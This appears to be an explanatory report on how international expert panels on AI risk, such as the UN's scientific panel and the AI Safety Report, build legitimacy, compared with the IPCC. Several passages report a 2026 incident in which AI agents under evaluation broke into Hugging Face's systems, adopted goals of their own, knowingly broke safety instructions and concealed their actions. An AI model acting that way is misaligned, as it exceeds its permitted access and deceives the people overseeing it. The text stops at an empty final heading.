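# International expert panels on AI risk: how they gain, keep and lose legitimacy

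## What an international expert assessment body is and which ones exist for AI

An international expert assessment body is an organisation that judges and summarises existing research for governments but does no research of its own. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reported since 1990 on what scientists know about the climate, how sure they are and what remains in dispute. Artificial intelligence now has two such bodies. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in August 2025.

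Assessments of this kind are common. *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (Haas, 2018) cites a count of 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help people make decisions. "Formal" means that outsiders can tell fairly easily who took part and who issued the result. Publication distinguishes an assessment from private advice to a minister. The word "selected" points to a difficulty, because someone has to choose which knowledge to include.

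An assessment body reports what the evidence supports. It leaves experiments to researchers, setting and enforcing rules to regulators, and trading off countries' interests to negotiators. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made these distinctions for AI before either of the two AI assessment bodies had published anything. They described a hypothetical "Commission on Frontier AI" that would build consensus on opportunities and risks, and assigned safety research and standard-setting to other institutions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They expected the commission to struggle with politicisation and a shortage of research to assess.

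In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly likewise asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It set up a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments and others to discuss what to do. Description and prescription are not always easy to separate. In September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, a short assessment of one issue, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief suggests that keeping AI safe may be becoming a question of collective security, and not only of how companies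 govern themselves. Few foreign ministries would read that suggestion as purely descriptive, even though it does not recommend a policy.

### The bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments. Hundreds of scientists review published work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, and the member governments approve the summaries. After the IPCC's first report in 1990, the UN General Assembly opened the talks that produced the UN climate convention. *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) calls the IPCC an exemplar of its kind. Most proposals for a similar body on AI use it as their starting point.

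IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, does for species and ecosystems roughly what the IPCC does for the climate. Governments set it up in 2012. Like the IPCC, it has a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that decides the panel's rules and approves its outputs.

The ozone assessment panels serve the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer. Separate panels cover the atmospheric science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing these substances. They report to the treaty's parties at least every four years to help them decide whether to tighten the controls.

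UNSCEAR, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, is the oldest of the six. In 1955, when atmospheric nuclear tests were spreading fallout, the General Assembly created it to estimate how much radiation people receive and what harm it does. Its members are states, which send scientists to represent them.

The AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI. Experts write it under a single chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments do not vote on its findings.

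The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there were more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. Its mandate is much wider than that of the AI Safety Report. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, ranging from the science of AI to child safety and culture. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

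### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) provides the usual framework for explaining why governments act on some assessments and ignore others. It builds the framework from a thought experiment. When one scientist advises one official, the main danger is that the scientist answers a question the official does not have, so the advice needs salience, which is relevance to an actual decision. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to choose whom to believe, so the advice also needs credibility, the belief that the findings are scientifically sound. If a second official with different interests joins, each official asks whether the other had a hand in choosing the experts or framing the problem, so the advice also needs legitimacy.

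Legitimacy is the belief among those affected by a body that its mandate, membership and procedures are fair and entitle it to be heard. An international panel has to satisfy nearly two hundred officials, many of whom suspect that information from abroad serves someone else's interests.

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment needs enough salience, credibility and legitimacy at once, in the eyes of several audiences, and that a serious lack of one can undo the other two. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its experts had chosen and largely ignored it. Their example of missing legitimacy is the early IPCC. Its founders had concentrated on protecting credibility through peer review and the vetting of participants, and participants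 from developing countries began to ask why the process included so few scientists and viewpoints from their part of the world.

Improving one quality of a panel can weaken another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Isolating the scientists from officials protects them from that suspicion but makes them more likely to answer questions officials did not ask. Excluding sceptics and non-mainstream experts may make a panel look more rigorous to scientists but less fair to everyone else. Wider participation can make the panel fairer, but it can also change the problem being studied so much that some of the original readers lose interest.

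Broader participation does not always have these drawbacks, and it sometimes brings in local knowledge that improves the science. It can also help to start with broad participation and narrow it later. The organisers of the US national climate assessment let regional groups shape the questions, then handed the analysis to a narrower set of experts.

The framework rests on case studies of water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, among others. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the framework's best-known journal version, claims only that efforts which manage all three qualities together "are more likely to be effective".

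Clark and colleagues likewise present their findings as propositions for later scholars to test. Nobody has measured the thresholds, which probably vary by issue. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* nevertheless uses the framework to study expert committees in health, with the labels quality, relevance and legitimacy.

All three qualities are judgements, and people can judge the same body differently. When the General Assembly created the UN AI panel without a vote, both main groups of speakers welcomed it, but for different reasons. According to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed sovereignty, equity and the full inclusion of developing countries. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union,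 stressed the panel's scientific independence. A change that pleased one group could easily make the other less supportive of the panel.

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Schmidt and Wood (2019) write about the European Union in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, but their terms also apply to assessment bodies. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part and whether those in charge respond to them. Throughput legitimacy comes from fair procedure, which they judge by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Output legitimacy comes from useful results, and for an assessment body it overlaps heavily with salience.

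Many scholars hold that input and output can substitute for each other, so that good results make up for thin participation and wide participation makes up for poor results. Good procedure cannot make up for the wrong participants or useless results, but bad procedure can discredit both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members of the UN AI panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. By Schmidt and Wood's reasoning, disclosure will not satisfy a critic who thinks company employees should not sit on the panel, but a member who hid a conflict could discredit sound findings.

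### The design choices

Most disagreements about how to build an assessment body concern one of seven choices.

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | What may the body assess, and may it recommend policy? | The UN AI panel covers only non-military AI |
| Appointment | Who picks the experts, and on what grounds? | The Secretary-General proposes the UN AI panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them |
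| Funding | Who pays, and does the public know? | The UN AI panel draws on existing UN resources and on voluntary gifts, which donors are to make public |
| Review | Who checks the drafts, and how often? | IPCC drafts go through two stages of review |
| Approval of text | Who has the last word on the summary? | Governments at the IPCC, the experts at the AI Safety Report |
| Leadership | One chair or several, and who chooses them? | The UN AI panel elects one co-chair from a developed and one from a developing country |
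| Reporting cycle | How often does the body report? | Every six to seven years at the IPCC, every year at the UN AI panel |

The choices constrain one another. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that the IPCC's slow cycle allows extensive review of its drafts. A panel that reports every year gives up some of that review, and he says thematic briefs get even less. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides the rules of procedure. Oweke writes that the states that founded the UN AI panel could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should decide its rules.

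### What would count as evidence

Legitimacy is a matter of belief, so a body's statutes can't establish whether it has any. The most visible sign is use by governments, as when the General Assembly opened treaty talks after the IPCC's first report. Clark and colleagues began by looking for policies that governments would not have adopted without an assessment, but found this test too narrow because assessments often work slowly, by changing who joins a debate, how they frame it and what they want from it. It is then hard to separate those changes from ones that would have happened anyway. Use can also reflect salience alone, since a government may quote a convenient finding from a body whose membership it considers unfair.

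Surveys of trust measure belief in a body's legitimacy more directly, but they need to separate audiences, because the average can be high even when one important government deeply distrusts the body. Continued participation is also evidence, because governments that keep sending nominees, comments and money, and scientists who keep giving their time, act as if the body is worth the trouble. Some governments may stay in order to slow the work down, however, so how participants behave has to be considered along with whether they attend.

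Durability is a body's capacity to keep working and being used through attacks, changes of leadership and loss of members or money. Quiet years provide little evidence of it. Better evidence would be that, after a scandal or the departure of a chair or funder, the body still publishes on schedule and governments still use its reports. Continued use matters because a body can publish for years without being read. The durability of the AI bodies has barely been tested. The UN AI panel produced a report and a brief within eight months of its members taking up their posts, but this quick output doesn't show that the panel will last. A formal test may come at the UN General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the resolution allows the Assembly to decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

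### Three views of who should decide

Some argue that governments should approve the findings, because officials who have debated and accepted a summary cannot easily disown it later and are more likely to find it relevant. The IPCC and IPBES follow this model. In the talks on the UN AI panel, developing countries asked for something much weaker. They wanted governments to have a limited way to give administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts.

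Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel, and their position leads to the second view, that experts should decide alone. Its defenders worry most about credibility. They argue that scientists must be free to publish what governments would rather not read, and that requiring every government's consent to a text gives each one a chance to weaken it. They also value speed, because AI can change a lot in a year.

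Holders of the third view oppose a UN panel, whoever approves its text. The Inquirer reported that a US delegate named Lovelace said Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes, and complained that the selection was not transparent. People who are not hostile to the UN can still object that a panel makes political choices and presents them as science. Somebody decides which risks to examine, whose research counts and how much agreement a finding needs. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters in July 2026 that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Scientists can defend that threshold, but it also determines how much the governments of 193 member states are told about unresolved doubts.

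## The case for letting governments approve the findings

The main argument for letting governments approve an expert assessment is that they will find it hard to disown afterwards. The IPCC's leaders have relied on this argument for years. In 2009 its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told leaders at a UN summit that their governments had approved the IPCC's latest report and therefore owned its contents. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on IPCC plenaries she observed between 2014 and 2022, reports a general expectation that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the UN climate talks.

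Almost any important finding will displease some government. If governments must approve the text, a government that dislikes a finding has to object while the authors are there to answer and other delegations are listening. If it then lets the finding stand, negotiators can use it as a starting point. A government that had no part in approving the text can wait until the negotiations and dismiss the report as the work of people it never chose.

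Approving a report doesn't oblige a government to act on its findings, or even to keep agreeing with them. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, but put a statement in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At that year's climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. De Pryck attributes the four countries' resistance to a fear that others would use the report to demand stronger action, which suggests that they thought the approved text carried weight. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

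The second argument is that government approval gives a say to countries with few experts on the panel. Only a third of the contributors to the IPCC's latest full assessment were academics from the Global South, according to De Pryck in an essay for the *Green European Journal*, but every member government may speak in the plenary. Companies in a handful of countries build nearly all frontier AI, and many of the people who study it work in those same countries. A country without such companies will struggle to place many experts on an AI panel, but under the IPCC model it would have the same formal right as the United States or China to question a sentence.

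Governments need staff and stamina to use their right to approve the findings. De Pryck finds that a small group of countries generally dominates the IPCC's approval sessions and that many governments don't attend. Approval also gives governments power over the findings, as well as a sense of owning them. In 1988 the United States, then the largest emitter, insisted on a panel run by governments because it feared the cost of regulation and wanted to keep some control.

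### From outline to acceptance

The IPCC (2013) describes the procedure in rules that its plenary has amended many times. Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials prepare a draft outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, chapter outline, timetable and budget. Governments therefore influence which questions a report addresses before anyone writes its chapters. According to De Pryck, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.

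Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The elected officers of the relevant working group select from these nominees and may add people whose publications they know. They must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author, and normally two or more, from developing countries. A government can nominate its own scientists but can't make the officers select them.

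The authors write a first draft from the published research, using calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for degrees of confidence. Where scientists disagree and more than one view has significant support, the authors must describe the competing views and the arguments for them. Other experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise it and send the second draft, with a first version of the summary for policymakers, to experts and governments for at least eight more weeks of review.

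Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that its authors properly consider every substantive comment. Leclerc recounts in *Procedures* that the IPCC created this role after critics accused some authors of ignoring its procedures in the 1990s.

Governments comment once more in writing on the summary, and then their delegates spend about a week approving it sentence by sentence, with the authors seated on a podium. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If a few delegations object, the chair may send them to the back of the room for a "huddle" with the authors. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

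Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated it line by line. The cover carries a notice that governments have not approved the report in detail. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but they may have to change a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list any such changes in writing.

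### What authors can refuse and governments can block

The written rules give authors limited protection in the plenary. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the leaders of the chapter teams "should be consulted" to make sure that it is. The risk to the IPCC's reputation protects authors more. De Pryck finds that governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. Authors can therefore refuse a sentence that the research does not support. They can also threaten to resign, as they did in 2014 when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

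However, authors can't make governments keep a sentence. In the Associated Press article *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, an ecologist who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, said scientists have a two-way valve that lets them move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out.

A government that loses an argument can ask for a footnote in the summary or have its reservation recorded in the minutes. Most prefer the minutes because few want to be publicly named as dissenters.

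### The Berlin deletion of 2014

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. The report ran to more than 2,000 pages. It had 235 authors from 58 countries and 900 outside reviewers (Knopf 2014). The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly.

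Governments were by then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and everyone in the room took the grouping of countries seriously. Global Issues' *IPCC Climate Report Calls for "Major Institutional Change"* (2014) describes a dispute between rich and middle-income countries over who should pay for climate action. Some rich countries wanted finer categories than "developed" and "developing".

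The authors defended the income groups over three days in a contact group. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives their reasons. Income predicted emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and researchers used it widely. The four groups kept similar countries together and different ones apart. Dividing countries by region, or into developed and developing, would have hidden how little the poorest countries emit.

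The opponents replied that a country's income at one moment does not show its past emissions, and that the World Bank had not designed its groups for climate questions. They also expected negotiators to use the categories against them, whatever disclaimer the authors attached. The authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods, but several countries still refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, the German economist who co-chaired the session, told the plenary that there was no consensus and proposed deleting the figures.

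The table compares some of the draft with the text that governments approved.

| Draft summary | Approved summary |
|---|---|
| Three figures and part of a fourth showing emissions by region or income group | Deleted |
| Two paragraphs on how emissions growth and emissions per person differ between regions and income groups | Deleted |
| References to the parts of the full report that use income groups | Deleted |
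| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of emissions growth from 2000 to 2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
| Scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involve emission cuts of 40–70% by 2050 | Kept, with figures for less strict targets added |

In the last two rows, governments tried to get text deleted and failed. Saudi Arabia wanted to drop the words "fossil fuels" and cover four decades instead of one. The approved sentence covers the longer period but still names fossil fuels and gives the recent share. Several developing countries called the 40–70% range prescriptive and asked the authors to remove it, but developed countries defended it and it stayed. A plenary can keep a finding in as well as remove one, provided enough delegations argue for it and its opponents eventually give way.

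The report's authors disagreed about how much the deletion mattered. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) describes the debate that followed in *Science* and elsewhere. The political scientist David Victor and his colleagues argued that a few countries had been able to block findings that many scientists had spent years checking. The economist Robert Stavins, one of the report's lead authors, complained that governments had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable.

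Edenhofer replied that the approved summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the full report. But in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from the German climate institute PIK, he complained that an attempt to debate facts and values openly had come under attack in Berlin. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors wanted to keep approval because it distinguishes the IPCC from all the other bodies that write technical reports.

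Both readings are partly right. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that compared the approved summary with a leaked draft, pointed out that the full report still contained the missing information, but the summary is the part people see. The summary also lost less than some accounts suggest. It still names economic and population growth as the most important drivers of rising carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, but it no longer shows which groups of countries were behind the rise, which is the information a negotiator would have wanted most.

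The episode also complicates the argument that government approval gives countries a voice. Madagascar and Saint Lucia were among the states that protested against the deletion. The countries with the most to gain from a figure showing how little the poorest emit had seats in the plenary, but they could not save the figure because a determined minority can prevail over a worried majority when approval requires consensus.

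### How approval usually changes a summary

The cuts made in Berlin were unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts sent to governments with the final texts of eight IPCC summaries published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27%, not counting words in figures and tables, although its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

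The team then examined every change to one summary, on the effects of climate change, and found 886. The authors had made 598 of them before the plenary opened, mostly in response to governments' written comments. These changes mainly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 made in the plenary had more to do with policy relevance, complete lists of examples, and emphasis. By a standard measure based on word and sentence length, four of the eight summaries became easier to read.

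These figures support Field's description of many government interventions as "incredibly helpful", but Field co-wrote the study and had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary the team examined most closely. The team also judged the purpose of each change itself, and counting changes gives a clearer verb the same weight as a lost figure. The study is good evidence that governments do not routinely gut these texts, but it can't show that the changes they force are minor.

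A contested finding can survive government approval. *Changing climate change* follows the carbon budget, the idea that the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted largely determines how far temperatures rise. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to it in 2013. The chapter's authors had expected the objections because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared for them when writing the chapter. Delegates approved the finding near the end, and Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

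After watching the approval of another 2014 summary, De Pryck (2021) doubted in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* that governments agree on individual statements at all. She argues that they agree on the document as a whole, after a long series of compromises in which authors and governments each try to get their perspectives into the text. If so, the claim that a government "owns" each sentence is too strong, since it may have accepted one sentence to get another. But it would still find it awkward to reject the whole document, and that may be enough for a negotiation.

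Politicians may also not know what is in a report that their government has approved. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* finds that members of Britain's parliament misjudge a central message of the IPCC, although the British government has approved the IPCC's summaries for decades.

### What governments asked for on AI

No government won the power to approve the UN AI panel's findings, and the developing countries did not ask for it. According to their former negotiator Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, they wanted a tenuous link for guidance on administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Neither request would have let governments change the findings. The richer countries refused the link, and the experts alone now control the panel's text. Oweke negotiated for one side, so this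 is only that side's account.

The request covered the early stages of an IPCC-style procedure but left out the last one, line-by-line approval of the summary. A state without an AI industry may gain more from the early stages anyway. If the outline has no chapter on, say, the use of imported AI systems in public hospitals, line-by-line approval comes too late to add one.

The UN AI panel has no plenary above it, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs both write and apply its rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. The link that developing countries wanted, which was refused, would have made the chairs and vice-chairs answerable to someone else.

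### The Oxford proposal

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a more ambitious version in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while the UN was still negotiating. Their three-layer design is meant to keep political buy-in without requiring consensus.

A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would sit at the top. Each region would have three or four seats, the rest would be open, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place. The council would approve the experts, any budget and the annual report.

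A committee of 15 to 20 experts below it would write that report. People who currently work for governments or industry could not join the committee. It would appoint four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each: one on capabilities and risks, one on effects on the economy and society, one on access to AI, and one on using AI for the UN's development goals. Up to three members of each group could have industry ties. The last two groups are meant largely to serve countries that use AI but don't build it.

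Morse and colleagues propose making the experts' text the default. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but each change to the wording would need a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes if all 40 members vote. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. If the objectors in Berlin were as few as Victor and his colleagues say, under this rule the figures would have stayed and the objectors could only have added a footnote.

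The rule has a drawback that the proposal covers only briefly. At the IPCC, governments can delete a finding but can't normally rewrite it against the scientists' wishes. On the proposed council, 27 governments could overrule the experts and put their own wording in the report. It would be hard to assemble 27 votes against a well-supported finding, but it could happen if the finding embarrassed many governments, as one about state surveillance might.

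States would also feel less ownership of the findings. A state that lost the vote could later say it had been outvoted, and more than 150 UN members would have no seat at any given time. Morse and colleagues answer that seats would rotate, and that the UN's nuclear and civil aviation agencies already work through councils of 35 and 36 states. But those councils oversee technical standards and budgets, and states probably find such decisions easier to delegate than a judgement on whether a rival's technology is dangerous.

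The General Assembly kept the 40 seats but gave them to individual experts. Governments vote on the panel's members but not on its reports.

### Delay and political filtering

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful in AI, but government approval accounts for little of that time. Under the IPCC's rules, the expert review lasts at least six weeks and each of the two later reviews at least eight, unless the plenary decides otherwise. With a week for approval, the minimum is 23 weeks. Experts also take part in the second review, so leaving governments out would save only the third review and the approval week, or about nine weeks.

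Nine weeks is a long time for a panel that reports every year, and the process could take longer if governments obstruct it. Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and governments have argued at length even over the timetable for its next reports. Morse and colleagues deal with delay by letting the working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as they finish them, before the council sees them. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, has a fast-track procedure for urgent assessments.

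The IPCC itself issues technical papers that governments review but do not approve. These papers may use only material from earlier IPCC reports, so a similar rule would have ruled out the UN AI panel's September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in. An intergovernmental AI panel would probably have to let its experts publish such briefs on their own authority and keep government approval for the annual report.

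The harder objection is that governments filter the findings. An AI summary that sorted serious incidents by the developer's home country would meet the same resistance as the income groups did in Berlin, this time from the states that matter most. Defenders of approval reply that the full report survives, and several researchers have proposed publicizing its chapters and technical summaries more. The IPCC also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is final, so anyone can see what was removed. A group called Scientist Rebellion leaked a draft of the IPCC's 2022 summary on limiting climate change before the report was final, because it feared that governments would weaken the text.

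Publishing the drafts does not reveal what the authors left out of them. De Pryck observes that authors learn from written comments which statements some government will never accept, and can censor themselves before the plenary meets. Mach and colleagues could not have measured all of this self-censorship, because their comparison began with the draft sent to governments for the last round of written comments. The authors had already received one round of government comments on the summary by then.

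## The case for leaving the findings to independent experts

Experts whose text doesn't need governments' approval have less reason to censor themselves to avoid objections. Yoshua Bengio made a broader version of this argument when he and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented the UN AI panel's first report on 1 July 2026. A journalist asked whether the panel would repeat the experience of the IPCC, which had spent decades describing climate change without telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth, according to the UN transcript. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen such wrangling had advised the panel to separate the science cleanly from the policy.

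Bengio objects to the panel itself making recommendations, which he said would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He does not want scientists to stay out of politics, though, and told the reporters that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the panel.

### Findings that governments might have blocked

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel warns that this concentration could "enable authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability.

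Delegates in Berlin deleted this sort of comparison between countries, and under the IPCC's rules the American or Chinese government could have pressed to have this one deleted too. The UN AI panel has two American and two Chinese members, but they serve as individuals, and their governments had no say over the text.

Neither government has much reason to hide its lead in AI, so the computing figures are a mild test of the panel's freedom. The September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in is a harder test because it deals with a failure at a leading American company. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. A US delegation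 that already opposed the panel would probably have fought those sentences in a plenary.

Expert control does not remove every obstacle to an unwelcome finding, because forty experts can also weaken a text to reach agreement among themselves. Ressa described the July report to reporters as "the minimum we all agree on".

### How much time expert control saves

The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The UN AI panel released its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. Under IPCC procedures, review and approval take at least 23 weeks, so even a draft finished on the last day of the attack could not have been released before 21 December.

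Leaving out governments explains only part of this difference. A body that dropped the government stages but kept the IPCC's two rounds of expert review would still need at least 14 weeks. The panel gathered the facts, wrote the brief and published it in ten weeks, so it can't have given the brief that much review. It issued the text as an "advance unedited version".

Defenders of expert control can more safely claim that it makes the timetable predictable. An expert panel chooses how much review to give up, whereas nobody knows in advance how long governments will argue. The AI Safety Report's early record supports this. Its organisers planned an interim edition for the second quarter of 2024 and a full one for the fourth. The interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the full one in January 2025, a few weeks late.

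### Who has the last word on the AI Safety Report

Under the rules for those two editions, one person makes the final decision. The rules appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which uses the project's original name.

| Role | Powers and duties |
|---|---|
| Chair | Decides the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording |
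| Writing group | Drafts the report; the chair appoints its members, who receive public credit |
| Senior advisers | Guide the writing group; the chair appoints them too |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Comments on drafts and advises the chair; governments nominate its members |
| Secretariat | Recruits the writers, collates the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits |

The nations at the Bletchley summit nominated 31 representatives to the advisory panel, and the UN nominated one more. The panel was to meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with the chair presiding. Governments could therefore see and criticise drafts through people they had chosen.

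If the advisory panel disagrees about the content, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they can't find one, the chair decides, and could keep a sentence even if all 31 national nominees objected to it. The panel then receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Under the same rules, the writers must say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves quickly, they may use sources that have not been peer-reviewed, but only if those sources are of high quality. They must also stay neutral on policy.

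This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for the findings. It also makes the report's legitimacy depend heavily on the chair, who picks the authors, presides over the meetings at which governments' nominees criticise their work, and rules on the criticism. The rules provide no appeal and no way to remove a chair who handles a dispute badly. A government that distrusts the chair can write a footnote or stop sending a nominee.

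Some governments may also notice how much of the project was British. The UK government commissioned Bengio as chair, published the rules and held the copyright in the first report. The rules called for a review before any later edition, but the basic division of roles seems to have survived. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, which looks ahead to the second edition, still describes an international panel that advises the chair.

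### How the UN chose its experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides authority among 40 members, none of whom has the last word. Resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 names to the General Assembly. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and, according to the panel's *FAQ*, drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat.

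Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The General Assembly then voted in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members for three years.

The UN General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. It also wanted the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to government nominees, and it allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The resulting panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

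The FAQ lists the selection criteria but not their weights. Balance and expertise can favor different candidates, and outsiders can't tell how the reviewers weighed the two. A broad membership may still help the panel's findings gain acceptance, since a developing country is less likely to dismiss a report as foreign when scientists from its own region helped write it.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The panel's *Panel Members* page listed no vice-chairs in September 2026, so the co-chairs may have to write and apply the panel's rules on their own.

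### The secretariat and the General Assembly

Governments wanted to protect the experts from UN agencies as well as from other governments. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator, explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore intended the UN's role to be administrative and logistical. They were also unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and asked for support from across the UN system.

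That office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Five UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs for the July 2026 report, and the UN University supplied three people to help edit and draft it. The panel says that the editors answer to its members on content and to the university only on administrative matters. It gives no equally specific assurance about the rapporteurs. More generally, it says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

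Governments have a formal way to tell the experts what they want to know. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. On 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the first report came out, Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly in New York. Bengio later recalled that member states asked many questions about the gap between countries that build AI and those that do not. Such meetings can make the panel's work more relevant without giving any government control over the wording of its reports. Experts may still feel pressure, however, because the Assembly appoints them and can decide whether the panel continues.

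### How the panel made its July 2026 report

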